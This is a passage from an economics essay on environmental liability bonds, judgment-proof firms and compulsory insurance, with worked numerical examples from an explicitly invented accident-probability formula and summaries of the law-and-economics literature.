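These figures come from an invented formula for accident probability, but overshooting is generally less of a worry when accidents are rare. A firm won't spend more on extra precaution than it expects to save in forfeitures, so the waste can't exceed the efficient accident probability multiplied by the overcharge. Here that is 0.05 percent of $100 billion, or $50 million. No such small limit applies to a bond that is too small, because it may make the accident much more likely.

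An excessive forfeiture can also stop worthwhile projects. The firm with $200 billion at stake puts its own costs at $269 million, although the project would cost society only $234 million with efficient precaution. If the project were worth $260 million, the firm would drop it, and society would lose a net benefit of about $26 million. That is much less than the $369 million society expects to lose when a firm with a $10 billion bond goes ahead with the bad project described earlier.

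### Mistaken firms and cautious owners

A bond leaves the firm, rather than the regulator, to estimate how well each precaution works. If the firm's estimate is wrong, even a full bond leads to the wrong amount of precaution. A firm with a $100 billion bond that thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they really are will spend $69.3 million on precaution, the same as a well-informed firm with a $10 billion bond. Raising the forfeiture tenfold would offset the error, but a regulator that knew this much about the risk could share its evidence with the firm instead.

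Risk aversion could instead increase precaution, since an owner who fears ruin might pay more than a dollar to avoid an expected loss of a dollar. But this isn't guaranteed, because money spent on precaution is gone even if the accident still happens, which leaves the owner poorer when money matters most.

Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, finds that some people who can't pay in full for the harm they might do take more care than some people who can. In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10, and people with assets of between 9 and 10 take more care than people with assets of 15.6 or more. Among people who can't pay in full, an accident takes everything, so those with more assets have more to lose and take more care. Once people can pay in full, the same payment of 10 hurts them less the richer they are, so they may take less care as their wealth grows.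 Friehe proves that they do if risk aversion falls with wealth and the accident is unlikely enough, or if risk aversion rises with wealth and the accident is likely enough.

This undermines the claim that poorer parties always take less care, but it does little to justify a small bond. The unusually careful people in Friehe's example can pay for at least nine tenths of the harm, and below that point care still falls as assets fall. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also think risk neutrality may be a fair assumption for firms, even though most individuals are probably risk-averse. A firm whose founder holds most of their wealth in its shares may behave more like an individual.

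Victims can be risk-averse too, and this affects how much a firm should forfeit. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, notes that insurance contracts often carry a loading of 30 to 40 percent, a charge on top of the claims the insurer expects to pay. Victims who can't insure cheaply bear a risk they would have paid to avoid. Franzoni argues that this supports higher damages under strict liability. On that view, a bond equal to the repair bill would be somewhat too small even if everyone knew the bill exactly.

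### Harms that are hard to price

Deaths, chronic pain and the loss of a wetland have no market price, and some harms are so great that no one could pay for them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite research by Galanter indicating that even for non-fatal injuries, most people do not receive full compensation.

If courts recognise only 60 percent of the harm from a $100 billion accident, the firm expects to forfeit $60 billion. It therefore spends $159 million on precaution instead of $184 million, which makes the accident about two thirds more likely. A larger bond does not help, because the firm would get the unused part back. A regulator could instead publish charges for deaths and environmental damage in advance and deduct them from the bond. People would disagree about the figures, but leaving out a harm would mean charging the firm nothing for it.

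### Firms that overspend to protect themselves

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm that an accident could bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little. It may take too much because the money it spends on precaution is no longer available to compensate victims, who therefore bear part of the cost. Beard also found that a wealthier firm doesn't necessarily take more care or leave its victims better off.

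For rare accidents, this effect can lead to excessive care only in a narrow range of cases. At the efficient level x*, another dollar of precaution reduces the accident probability by 1/L. A firm with assets A then has A − x* left to lose, so the dollar saves it (A − x*)/L, at a real cost to the firm of 1 − p(x*). The firm spends more than x* only if the saving is greater than the cost:

(A − x*)/L > 1 − p(x*)

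If an accident has a 20 percent chance of happening even with efficient care, the firm starts to overspend once its remaining assets cover 80 percent of the loss. For the $100 billion accident, p(x*) is 0.05 percent, so the firm's remaining assets must cover at least 99.95 percent of the loss before it overspends. Once the firm can comfortably afford both the precaution and the full loss, it returns to x*. So it overspends only if its assets are between about $100.13 billion and $100.18 billion, and then only by the trivial amount given earlier.

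Miceli and Segerson describe another motive for overspending on precaution. Suppose a firm has $3 million, and a lawsuit would cost the firm and its victims $2 million in total. If the firm spends $1 million on precaution, legal costs would use up the remaining $2 million, so victims have no reason to sue. A small firm might do this, but a firm with $10 billion would have to spend almost all of it on precaution to deter the victims of a catastrophe from suing.

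Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon raise a more basic objection to Beard's result, which requires the firm to keep spare cash that it would lose in an accident. They ask why shareholders would leave the cash there. If the firm immediately pays out its profits as dividends, each dollar spent on precaution reduces the dividends by a dollar, whether or not an accident follows. Victims then bear none of the cost of precaution, and the firm takes too little care, as in Shavell's model. Van 't Veld and coauthors allow one exception, for a firm that buys its precautions on credit from lenders who charge the same however careful it is.

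The effect also depends on how often the firm can adjust its spending on precaution. If it decides once a year and the yearly chance of an accident is 5 percent, a dollar of precaution effectively costs it 95 cents. If it decides every week, the chance of an accident before the next decision is only about 0.1 percent, so the dollar costs it 99.9 cents. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) concludes that the effect requires quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter even when they hold.

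### Competition from firms with little to lose

Dividends remove the reason for overspending, but like some other financial decisions, they also reduce what the firm could lose. Van 't Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. They connect the increase with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed dollar limits on liability for spills, although much of the increase may have come before the law. When the law passed, one Texas oil trader offered to carry the liability for refiners' oil by owning it until delivery, for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel.

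Competition can worsen the problem by favoring firms that can't pay for the damage they cause. A firm worth $1 million might have one machine with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of damage. The firm expects to lose $10,000 a year. A rival worth $10 million with ten such machines can pay for an accident in full, so it expects to lose $100,000 a year on each machine. The small firm can charge less because the public bears most of its risk. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, only the smallest firms survive if large firms have no advantage in production or safety. Requiring every firm to post a bond for the full $10 million would remove the small firm's advantage. The large firm's existing assets can't remove it, because they don't change how much the small firm can lose.

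Van 't Veld and colleagues show that market power never fully solves the problem, even though high profits give a monopoly more to lose. A monopoly has enough to lose to take efficient care only if it charges too high a price.

### Prevention in place of containment

The exposure needed for efficient care also depends on what the precautions do. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest compare four cases, assuming strict liability and a fixed limit on what the firm can pay:

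| What precaution changes | Example | What a firm with too little exposure does | Exposure needed for efficient precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chance of an accident | A pilot's care in flying | Takes too little precaution | The largest possible loss |
| Only the damage | Keeping noise down at night | Takes no precaution | The loss that remains with efficient precaution, plus x*/p |
| Both, through one measure | A motorist slowing down | Takes too little precaution | More than the loss that remains with efficient precaution |
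| Both, through separate measures | Navigation equipment and lifeboats | Doesn't limit the damage, and may do too little or too much to prevent accidents | More than the loss that remains with efficient precaution |

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that a firm may spend too much on preventing an accident and nothing on limiting the damage, even if it could have paid for all the harm that efficient precautions would have left. Unlike Beard's effect, this overspending doesn't depend on victims bearing part of the cost of precaution, so it can still matter when accidents are rare.

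Suppose the firm facing the $100 billion accident could buy a containment system for $40 million that would cut the damage to $20 billion. The best plan for society is to install the system and spend another $104 million on prevention. The total cost is $194 million, including $50 million in expected harm.

A firm with a $40 billion bond could follow the efficient plan and pay the $20 billion in full if an accident happened. But its own expected cost is lower, about $189 million instead of $194 million, if it leaves out the containment system and spends $139 million on prevention. An accident is then half as likely as under the efficient plan, so the firm would look unusually safe to an inspector who checked only accident rates. But an accident would do five times the damage, and the expected total cost to society rises to $264 million.

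Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend a negligence rule for such cases, with damages equal to the actual harm. If the law required both the containment system and $104 million of prevention, a firm that complied would spend $144 million and owe nothing after an accident. The firm would comply even with a bond as small as about $16.4 billion. The rule requires a court to check both precautions, which is easier for the containment system than for the daily work of preventing accidents.

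Under strict liability, the firm installs the containment system only if it has more than about $44.5 billion at stake. If the regulator set the bond at $20 billion, the loss from a plant with containment, the firm would therefore not install it. To be sure of efficient precaution without knowing what containment costs, the regulator would have to base the bond on the $100 billion loss from a plant without containment.

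## Why regulators seldom require a bond as large as the worst case

A $100 billion bond leads a firm to take efficient precaution against a $100 billion accident, but maintaining the bond costs money. A surety charges a fee, a bank requires collateral, and a firm that deposits its own cash can't use it for anything else. When these costs are taken into account, the best bond is smaller than the loss, often much smaller.

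### The carrying cost

Write r for the carrying cost, the cost of keeping each dollar of bond in place for as long as the project lasts. Society's total cost is now

x(B) + p(x(B))L + rB

where x(B) is the precaution the firm chooses with a bond of B at stake and nothing else to lose.

Another dollar of bond makes the firm spend x′(B) more on precaution, which changes the sum of precaution spending and expected harm by x′(B)(1 + p′(x)L). Because the firm chooses x so that −p′(x)B = 1, this change equals x′(B)(1 − L/B), which is zero when B = L. Reducing the bond slightly below L therefore has almost no effect on that sum, but it saves r for every dollar of reduction. So if r is above zero, the best bond is smaller than the loss.

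The invented formula for the $100 billion accident can illustrate the sizes involved, though its figures come from no published study. If r is 1 percent, cutting the bond from $100 billion to $99 billion saves $10 million in carrying cost and adds about $2,500 to the combined cost of precaution and expected harm. Under this formula x′(B) is 50/B, so the best bond solves rB² + 50B = 50L, in millions of dollars, which gives $20 billion. The total cost to society is then $554 million, compared with $1,234 million for the full bond. The smaller bond makes the accident five times as likely and raises the combined cost of precaution and expected harm by $120 million, but it lowers the carrying cost by $800 million.

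| Carrying cost, r | Best bond | Accident probability | Total cost with the best bond ($ millions) | Total cost with a $100 billion bond ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | 0.05% | 234 | 234 |
| 0.1% | $50 billion | 0.1% | 300 | 334 |
| 0.5% | $27 billion | 0.19% | 439 | 734 |
| 1% | $20 billion | 0.25% | 554 | 1,234 |
| 2.5% | $13.2 billion | 0.38% | 792 | 2,734 |
| 5% | $9.5 billion | 0.53% | 1,068 | 5,234 |

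Without a bond, the project costs society $2 billion. If r is above about 1.8 percent, a full bond costs more than that, so society would do better with no bond. A bond of $2.5 billion or less is also worse than none on this measure, because it costs money to carry and adds no precaution.

The best bond is also smaller for longer projects, because r is the bond's cost over the whole project. If a bond costs 1 percent a year and has to stay in place for ten years, r is about 10 percent, and the best bond for the same accident risk falls to $6.8 billion.

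The $20 billion bond is best only if the project ought to go ahead. With that bond, the firm expects to pay $354 million, including the carrying cost, so it would go ahead with a project worth $400 million even though the project costs society $554 million. A bond of about $24 billion would stop that project. The full bond would too, but it would also stop a project worth $1 billion, from which society would have gained $446 million with the $20 billion bond. The calculation also gives no extra weight to compensating victims. With a $20 billion bond, the victims of an accident would bear $80 billion of the harm themselves, and if that would ruin them, there is a case for a larger bond.

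### Real costs and transfers

Only part of what a firm pays to carry a bond is a cost to society. Boyd separates the costs that assurance rules create from those they redistribute. When a rule makes a firm pay for damage it would otherwise have left to the public, the firm's profits fall, but society as a whole is no poorer. The costs to society are those that would not exist without the rule, such as drawing up contracts, checking the firm's finances, doing the paperwork and settling disputes over coverage.

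Only part of a surety's fee belongs in r. If the surety charges 1 percent and expects to lose a quarter of that in payouts it can't recover from the firm, that quarter is harm already included in p(x)L, and adding it to r would count it twice. Interest on a cash deposit is also a transfer when the government keeps it, because the treasury gains what the firm loses.

Tied-up capital is harder to classify. Suppose a firm could earn 10 percent a year in its own business, but its deposit earns 4 percent in government bonds. The firm sees the gap of 6 percentage points as a carrying cost, but part of it is a reward for bearing business risk, which nobody bears while the money sits in government bonds. The rest is a real cost if the firm can't borrow to replace the money and has to give up a good investment.

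If the carrying cost r were entirely a transfer, the best bond would again be $100 billion, although the firm would still pay rB and might drop a worthwhile project because of it. If r is 1 percent and half of it is a real cost, the best bond is $27 billion.

Boyd collects bond prices from the 1990s, mostly between 1 and 3 percent of face value a year. In US government figures for 1994, an uncollateralised environmental bond cost 2.5 percent on the first $100,000 and 0.75 percent on the amount above $2.2 million. Cover for offshore oil platforms cost only about 0.1 percent. White, Doole and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation and pollution*, assume a charge of 2.5 percent for mining bonds in Western Australia, plus up to 2.5 percent for the borrowing that a bond displaces. All these prices are for bonds far smaller than $20 billion, so they are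 not a safe guide to the price of a bond that large.

Firms tend to exaggerate the burden in advance. Before the US Coast Guard began enforcing assurance rules for ships under the Oil Pollution Act, the worst-case forecast of their cost was $450 million a year. Boyd reports that combined premiums were $70 million two years after the rules took effect. He concludes that the real costs are low and that coverage should equal the "maximum realistic environmental cost". But in the $100 billion example, even a real carrying cost of 0.1 percent halves the best bond. Boyd's advice is right if the real cost is close to zero, or if guaranteed compensation is worth a good deal in itself.

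A regulator can also use a smaller bond alongside other rules. Gerard (2000), in *The law and economics of reclamation bonds*, argues that bonds on mines help to enforce clean-up standards but don't necessarily produce efficient outcomes, and that they should complement liability rather than replace it. White and colleagues start from the principle that a policy with two aims generally needs two instruments, and they want both to have money available if a mining company fails and to get the company to repair land promptly. In their case study of a mineral sands company, a tax on damaged land was the most efficient policy under most assumptions, and a tax combined with a bond served both aims. The tax works because an inspector can measure damaged land, but an inspector can't measure hidden precautions.

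### Firms that can't raise the money

Employers have a similar problem with workers they can't watch. In theory, an employer could take a deposit from each new worker and keep it if the worker shirked. Labour economists have studied what makes this difficult. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, working paper 1991, journal article 1993) applies their lessons to the bond that Costanza and Perrings had proposed and examines three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

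A liquidity constraint is a shortage of cash or credit that stops someone from paying now for something that would be worth it later. An honest new worker, for example, may have no savings for a deposit. A bond can also leave a solvent firm short of money, because it ties up operating capital and reduces how much banks will lend it. Shogren and colleagues used farm pollution as their main example. Govindasamy, in the 1993 dissertation *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*, names liquidity constraints as a major reason bonds are unattractive for farming.

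The three economists also considered substitutes for bonds that employers use, including pay that rises with years of service. Workers who expect higher pay later would lose it if they were fired, even though they never had to put up a deposit. A firm whose operating licence will become more valuable is in a similar position, provided the regulator can credibly threaten to revoke it.

Surety markets can make the shortage worse. Boyd cites a 1988 finding by the US General Accounting Office that sureties had tightened their terms and wanted large amounts of collateral, which left small and mid-sized coal operators short of cash. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) described another drop in the supply of these bonds. However, when the General Accounting Office reviewed national forests in 1987, it found no case where the cost of a guarantee stopped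 an operator from mining. Those guarantees covered the cost of restoring land, which is usually far less than the cost of a catastrophe.

A bond equal to the worst case would shut out some firms whose projects are worth doing. Suppose a firm has $5 billion at stake and can't raise more. It spends $35 million on preventing the $100 billion accident, which leaves a 1 percent chance that it happens, so the project costs society about $1,035 million. The public is better off without the project if it is worth $600 million, but if it is worth $1.5 billion, society gains $465 million by letting the firm go ahead, even with too little precaution. Requiring the full bond would prevent that gain. In a 2005 article, Shavell finds the same drawback in minimum asset requirements.

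Society may lose nothing if a richer firm takes over the project. With $100 billion at stake, the new owner would take efficient precaution, and the $1.5 billion project would yield a net gain of $1.266 billion before carrying costs. But there may be no buyer, or only one, which could offer the small firm very little. If only two or three firms in the world can post the bond, they may also charge customers higher prices.

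Large firms can gain from a bond requirement. Boyd points out that a large firm may satisfy an assurance rule with little more than audited accounts, while a small firm has to pay an insurer or a surety. If the requirement is $10 billion and the carrying cost is 1 percent, a firm that buys its bond pays $100 million that its larger rival does not. An insurance industry representative told Congress in 1995 that larger operators had bought many of the small towboat companies on southern US waterways. When pressed to name firms that the Oil Pollution Act had forced out of business, the representative could name only three companies that had stopped carrying one type of oil. Some of the shift towards large firms may be desirable, where small firms charged low prices because they were judgment-proof.

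### Regulators who might keep the money

A regulator that holds a firm's bond may be tempted to keep it as revenue, even if the firm has done everything required. Govindasamy calls this government moral hazard. An employer who holds a worker's deposit has a similar reason to accuse the worker of shirking.

Suppose there is a chance w that the regulator wrongly keeps the bond after a harmless project. Avoiding an accident then saves the firm only (1 − w)B on average, so it stops adding precautions where

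−p′(x)(1 − w)B = 1

If w, the chance of wrongful forfeiture, is 1, the firm loses the bond whatever it does and has no reason to take care. A small w has little effect on precaution but a large effect on whether the firm starts the project. With a $100 billion bond and a w of 1 percent, the firm spends only about $500,000 less on precaution, but its expected loss rises by $1 billion, equal to the carrying cost of the bond at 1 percent. Because this expected loss grows with the bond, a firm has to trust whoever holds the bond more when the bond is larger.

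A neutral adjudicator reduces w by taking the decision away from the party that would benefit. Boyd thinks firms have little reason to fear confiscation if the bond agreement sets clear conditions and independent courts can review the government's actions. In a 1992 case, Pennsylvania's hearing board ruled against the state's environmental agency, which had refused to release a coal company's bond because of polluted water beside a road. The agency hadn't shown that the water came from the mine. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Forest Service decision to raise a mine's bond, citing evidence that conditions at the site had not worsened.

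The coal company won because the agency had to prove that the mine was responsible. Under the Costanza and Perrings scheme, the burden of proof would have fallen on the company. Torsello and Vercelli's *Environmental Bonds* (1998) describes a version in which the agency may also use part of the deposits to run the scheme, which would give it a financial interest in large bonds and slow refunds. Costanza and Cornwell's quasi-judicial body would reduce this conflict of interest, especially if forfeited money went to victims or to a fund outside the agency's control. But even a neutral judge needs a workable test for returning the money, and the General Accounting Office's 1987 review described the Forest Service's restoration standards as "generally subjective and difficult to measure".

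The last limit Shogren and colleagues examine is legal restrictions. Common-law courts, for example, generally won't enforce a private contract that makes someone forfeit far more than the harm they caused. This would hinder any scheme that multiplies the forfeiture to make up for undetected harm, or that takes the whole bond after every accident. Legislation can permit these larger forfeitures, however. Boyd describes "penal" bonds for mines, which let the state keep the full amount even if the failure was cheap to fix. Courts in Pennsylvania and Kentucky upheld such forfeitures in 1983, and the Pennsylvania court did not require the state to prove its exact losses.

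A government that wants to maximise its revenue may also reasonably set bonds below the full cost of cleaning up a mine or well, as Yang and Davis (2021) show in *Why don't environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?* A large bond drives some operators away, and the government loses its share of their profits. If that loss is greater than what the large bond is expected to save on clean-up, a smaller bond leaves the government better off financially. The best choice depends mainly on how many operators the regulator expects to leave. Yang and Davis find this reasoning consistent with Western Australia's decision to refund bonds to companies with strong balance sheets and Texas's decision to require full-cost bonds for onshore wells.

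Insley, in *Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup*, finds the same trade-off in a model of a natural gas well with uncertain gas prices. In one plausible case, a strict bond protects the government from clean-up costs but does not increase the well's total value to the company and the government together. Both models concern clean-up costs that fall on the government. If an accident would mainly hurt people who have no claim on the treasury, a government that considers only its own budget has even less reason to require a large bond.

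### Estimating and revising the worst case

Most experience with bonds comes from mines and landfills, where the firm knows in advance what work it must do when the site closes. Even there, Boyd notes, the cost depends on whether plants grow back and whether the ground stays stable for decades. The cost of an oil spill is even harder to predict because it varies with the cargo, the place and the weather.

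Some US programmes use a formula to set the required cover. For a ship, the cover depends on its size, type and cargo. For an offshore platform, it depends on the location and on the worst-case discharge, which regulators in the 1990s took to be about four times the oil that would escape on the first day of an uncontrolled flow. The resulting requirements ranged from $10 million to $150 million. Anyone can check a formula like this, but it may miss differences in risk between sites.

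Other programmes ask the firm for an estimate, and a low estimate saves the firm money every year. Boyd cites an Environmental Protection Agency study in which 89 of 100 landfill operators underestimated the cost of closing their sites, by a total of $450 million. In Pennsylvania in the mid-1980s, restoring an acre of surface coal mine cost an average of $6,200, but the average bond was $730 an acre. General Accounting Office testimony suggested that states had accepted the mine operators' figures uncritically. Boyd recommends audits by certified outsiders, though regulators would also have to make sure the auditors did not depend on the firms for future work.

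When carrying a bond is costly, the best bond grows more slowly than the loss, so misjudging the worst case does less damage than one might expect. In the $100 billion example with r at 1 percent, a regulator who thought the loss was $200 billion would set the bond at $29 billion instead of $20 billion, which would cost society about $32 million. Larger mistakes are more serious, and underestimates are worse than overestimates. Mistaking a $1 trillion loss for a $100 billion one would cost society about $1.2 billion, while the opposite mistake would cost about $370 million. A regulator in doubt should therefore lean towards the higher estimate, but still set the bond well below it.

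Regulators can correct their estimates as they learn more, but they often raise bonds late. Boyd reports that the bond for the Zortman-Landusky mine in Montana rose from $750 an acre in 1982 to $37,000 in 1998. Some oil and gas wells may still have had the bonds required in the 1940s and 1950s, unadjusted for inflation. Disputes can also last for years. In South Carolina, the state, a landfill owner and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued from 1989 to 2000 over a clean-up fund that began at $114 million and ended at about $133 million.

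A firm may be least able to post more money when its site turns out to be more dangerous than expected. When the US government sought financial assurance from Power Engineering, a metal refinisher in Colorado with a record of hazardous-waste violations, the company threatened to go bankrupt or abandon the plant. A court ordered the company to provide $3.5 million anyway. A larger company that made the same threat might well get a postponement, especially if it employed many people.

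A regulator can instead start with a high bond and reduce it as the evidence improves. An appeals board at the US Department of the Interior said in a 1998 mining case that the government should have required a bond large enough to cover the uncertain risk to groundwater, and could have reduced it if later studies resolved the uncertainty. This gives the firm a reason to pay for those studies, as Perrings intended. But the firm also has to post the largest bond at the start, before the project has earned anything, which is hardest on firms with little capital.

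## Insurers and lenders in place of a bond

A firm that can't raise $100 billion for a bond may still be able to afford $100 billion of insurance. If the firm takes efficient precaution, the $100 billion accident has a 0.05 percent chance of happening, so a fair premium, which covers only the claims the insurer expects to pay, would be $50 million.

The insurer still needs access to $100 billion. If it set that much aside for this firm alone, at a carrying cost of 1 percent, it would have to add $1 billion to the premium, and insurance would cost as much as the bond. Insurance is cheaper when the same capital can back many policies, which works as long as the accidents are unlikely to happen together. The policy's effect on precaution depends on how much the insurer knows about what the firm does.

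### Precautions the insurer can see

If the insurer sees everything the firm spends on precaution and charges p(x)L for full cover, the firm pays x + p(x)L. This is the whole cost to society, so the firm spends the efficient $184.4 million. If it spent only $69.3 million, as an uninsured firm with $10 billion at stake would, its premium would rise from $50 million to $500 million.

Like a full bond, the policy makes the firm drop the $200 million project, because precautions and premiums would cost $234 million. A firm with $300 million could comply with this rule but could not post the bond.

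### Precautions the insurer can't see

If the insurer can't see the firm's precautions, it has to charge the same premium whatever the firm spends on them. A fully insured firm loses nothing in an accident and can't lower its premium by being careful, so it spends nothing on precautions. The insurer expects this and charges $2 billion, which is the 2 percent chance of an accident times the $100 billion loss. A firm with $10 billion and no insurance would have kept that chance down to 0.5 percent, so compulsory insurance makes an accident four times as likely.

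Shavell proves both results in the 1986 paper and uses the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on a nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections or better operator training if these wouldn't affect its premium or cover. Without the policy, it would risk losing its own $200 million.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm itself pays, restores some of the incentive. The firm chooses its precautions as if the deductible were a bond. The table shows the results for a firm with $10 billion in assets and nothing else to lose.

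| Insurance | Precaution ($ millions) | Accident probability | Firm's own expected cost ($ millions) | Total cost to society ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0.5% | 119 | 569 |
| Full cover, insurer sees precaution | 184.4 | 0.05% | 234 | 234 |
| Full cover, insurer can't see it | 0 | 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $5 billion deductible, insurer can't see it | 34.7 | 1% | 1,035 | 1,035 |
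| Deductible of everything the firm has left, insurer can't see it | 66.9 | 0.52% | 592 | 592 |

In the last row, an accident would still take everything the firm has, but the firm takes slightly less care than it would without insurance because the $475 million premium leaves it only about $9.5 billion to lose. In the 2005 article, Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard to distinguish it from the usual kind, in which the insurer pays a bill the firm would otherwise pay. The effect is small here, but it can be large when the premium is a large share of the firm's wealth.

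*Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes making this kind of policy compulsory. The insurer would pay only after the company had used up its own assets. Seshimo argues that companies would then raise money from shareholders to build a reserve large enough to cover the largest liability they expect, so they would no longer be judgment-proof.

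The running example shows why a firm might do this. An insurer that can see the firm's reserve can work out how careful the firm will be, and will charge less when the reserve is larger. Raising the deductible from $10 billion to $20 billion would cut the firm's expected cost from $569 million to $354 million, so it is worth doing if holding the extra $10 billion costs less than $215 million. With a carrying cost of 1 percent, the firm would stop at $20 billion. This is also the size of the best bond, because the firm now bears all the costs that the regulator would have weighed. The firm would build a full $100 billion reserve only if holding the money cost nothing. The insurer would also need to know that the reserve would still be there after an accident, and might ask the firm to deposit it.

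An insurer that can't watch the firm may still be able to investigate after an accident. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), notes that an insurer can deny cover to anyone who took less care than the policy required, and that this gives the same incentive as a premium based on care. But that result assumes the injurer can pay for the harm. Suppose the policy requires $184.4 million of precaution and the firm has $10 billion. If the firm spends only $69.3 million, it saves $115 million and faces an expected loss of $50 million from being refused cover. The firm faces the same choice under a negligence rule and, as before, will comply only if it has about $36.8 billion at stake. If the insurer can also refuse to pay the victims, they may be left with only the firm's $10 billion.

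Insurers can also raise premiums after a claim. That works reasonably well for drivers, who make small claims and then need to renew. It does less to deter a catastrophe, because the firm can close rather than pay a premium that is more than the business is worth.

### Why the firm won't buy the policy itself

The table also shows why the law has to require this insurance. Even on the best terms, full cover and precautions together cost the firm with $10 billion about $234 million, compared with $119 million if it goes uninsured. Most of the premium would go toward the $90 billion of harm that the firm could never have paid for.

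Buying less cover doesn't help, because the firm would pay for a policy that didn't save it from bankruptcy. If the chance of an accident, p, is 0.5 percent, a $5 billion policy would cost $25 million, and the accident would still bankrupt the firm. To get anything from a policy, the firm has to buy enough cover, q, to stay solvent. It then expects to pay pq in premiums and p(L − q) for the uninsured part of the loss, L, which add up to pL however large the policy is. Without insurance, it expects to lose only pA, where A is its assets, which are smaller than L. Shavell therefore concludes in Proposition 2 that a risk-neutral judgment-proof party never buys liability insurance, whether or not insurers can see its precautions.

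In the same model, whether risk-averse parties buy liability insurance depends on their assets. If insurers can see precautions, parties with assets below a critical level buy no insurance, and those above it buy full cover. If insurers can't see precautions, the critical level is higher, and parties above it buy only partial cover.

Many firms do buy liability insurance. Shavell cites figures showing that insurers made over 90 percent of US tort payments in 1990. Most accidents cost less than the firm is worth, and insurance against those accidents covers losses the firm would otherwise pay itself. Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large firms often buy policies for the services that come with them, such as help with preventing losses and handling claims. So a firm that has insurance may still not be covered for a catastrophe.

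A government could instead ban liability insurance. The Soviet Union did, apparently because it feared that insurance would weaken deterrence. If insurers can't see precautions, a ban can increase care by keeping all of a risk-averse party's assets at stake. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $20,000 buys $25,000 of cover against claims that could reach $100,000, and takes less care as a result. The economist M. K. Polborn argued in 1998 that a ban can never be worthwhile. Shavell replies that Polborn's result depends on every accident causing the same loss, so that anyone who buys insurance buys enough to compensate victims fully. When losses vary, people may buy enough cover to remove their incentive to prevent small accidents but not enough to fully compensate victims of large ones. But a ban would not affect a risk-neutral judgment-proof firm, which would not buy insurance anyway.

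### Policies with low limits

Insurance mandates usually set a fixed amount of cover, which may be far below the worst-case loss. Under the typical rule that Shavell studies in his 2005 article, a party's cover and remaining assets must add up to a required total. If the insurer can see what precautions are taken, a party that has to buy cover takes as much care as it would if it had that total of its own money at stake.

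Without a requirement, a firm with $1 billion would spend nothing on preventing the $100 billion accident. If its assets and insurance must total $10 billion, the firm takes the same precautions as it would with a $10 billion bond, which still leaves the accident ten times as likely as it should be. A firm that already has $10 billion meets the requirement without buying insurance, so the rule doesn't change what it does.

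If every firm has to buy a $10 billion policy regardless of its assets, a firm with $10 billion in assets has about $20 billion at stake. It would spend $104 million on precaution, which is still $80 million too little.

A low limit also gives the insurer little reason to check on its client. Suppose inspections would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. They would save the public $1.5 billion in expected harm, but they would save an insurer with a $1 billion policy only $15 million in expected claims, so the insurer wouldn't pay more than $15 million for them.

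The insurer has even less interest in containment. With a $10 billion limit, it would pay out $10 billion whether or not the firm built the $100 million system that cuts the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion. It would therefore offer no discount for the system, and the firm wouldn't build it.

If the insurer can't see a firm's precautions, a low-limit policy does little to weaken the firm's incentive to prevent a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would bankrupt the firm with or without the policy. The policy does more to weaken the firm's incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because it covers them in full.

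### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

A regulator could instead require every firm to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell's 2005 article compares the best such rule with the best insurance requirement, which firms can also meet with their own assets.

If insurers can observe precautions, an insurance requirement is better than an asset minimum. Requiring full cover for the $100 billion accident shuts out only firms that can't pay $234 million for precautions and the premium. An asset minimum of $234 million would shut out the same firms, but it wouldn't make the others more careful. A firm with $1 billion would meet the minimum and spend nothing on precaution. Raising the minimum to $100 billion would solve that problem, but it would shut out nearly every firm.

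When insurers can't see precautions, either compulsory insurance or an asset minimum may be better. Insurance is better if care makes little difference and the main aim is to keep people out of activities they shouldn't take part in. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, regardless of care. Two thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. Compulsory full insurance costs 10, which deters the first group but not the second, as long as they can pay the premium. An asset minimum has to be 50 to deter the first group, and it also excludes people in the second group with assets between 10 and 50.

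Asset minimums can be better than insurance requirements if buying insurance would lead otherwise careful people to stop taking care. Shavell's example uses the precaution that costs 2.49, which people with assets of 50 take and people with slightly less don't. Half the people have assets of 20 and half have 50, and the activity is worth either 5 or 13 to them. An asset minimum of 50 keeps out the people with 20, who don't take care. An insurance requirement has to exceed 86.66 to keep them out, and people with 50 must then buy insurance too. The premium leaves them with less than 46.4, so the precaution saves them at most 2.32, which is less than it costs, and they stop taking it.

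Even when insurers can observe precautions, Shavell finds that the best coverage requirement may be less than the full loss, because some people can't pay the premium for an activity that is worth more to them than it costs society. This is less of a problem for firms, which can often borrow against future earnings.

Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework the comparison for precautions that reduce the damage without affecting the chance of an accident. Insurance still does better than a pure asset rule if insurers can observe precautions, but the size of the best asset minimum changes. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always below the loss, since a firm with assets slightly below the loss takes nearly efficient care and excluding it gains little. In Kim and Koh's model, a firm takes either efficient care or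 none, so a firm just below the threshold takes no more care than one with no assets.

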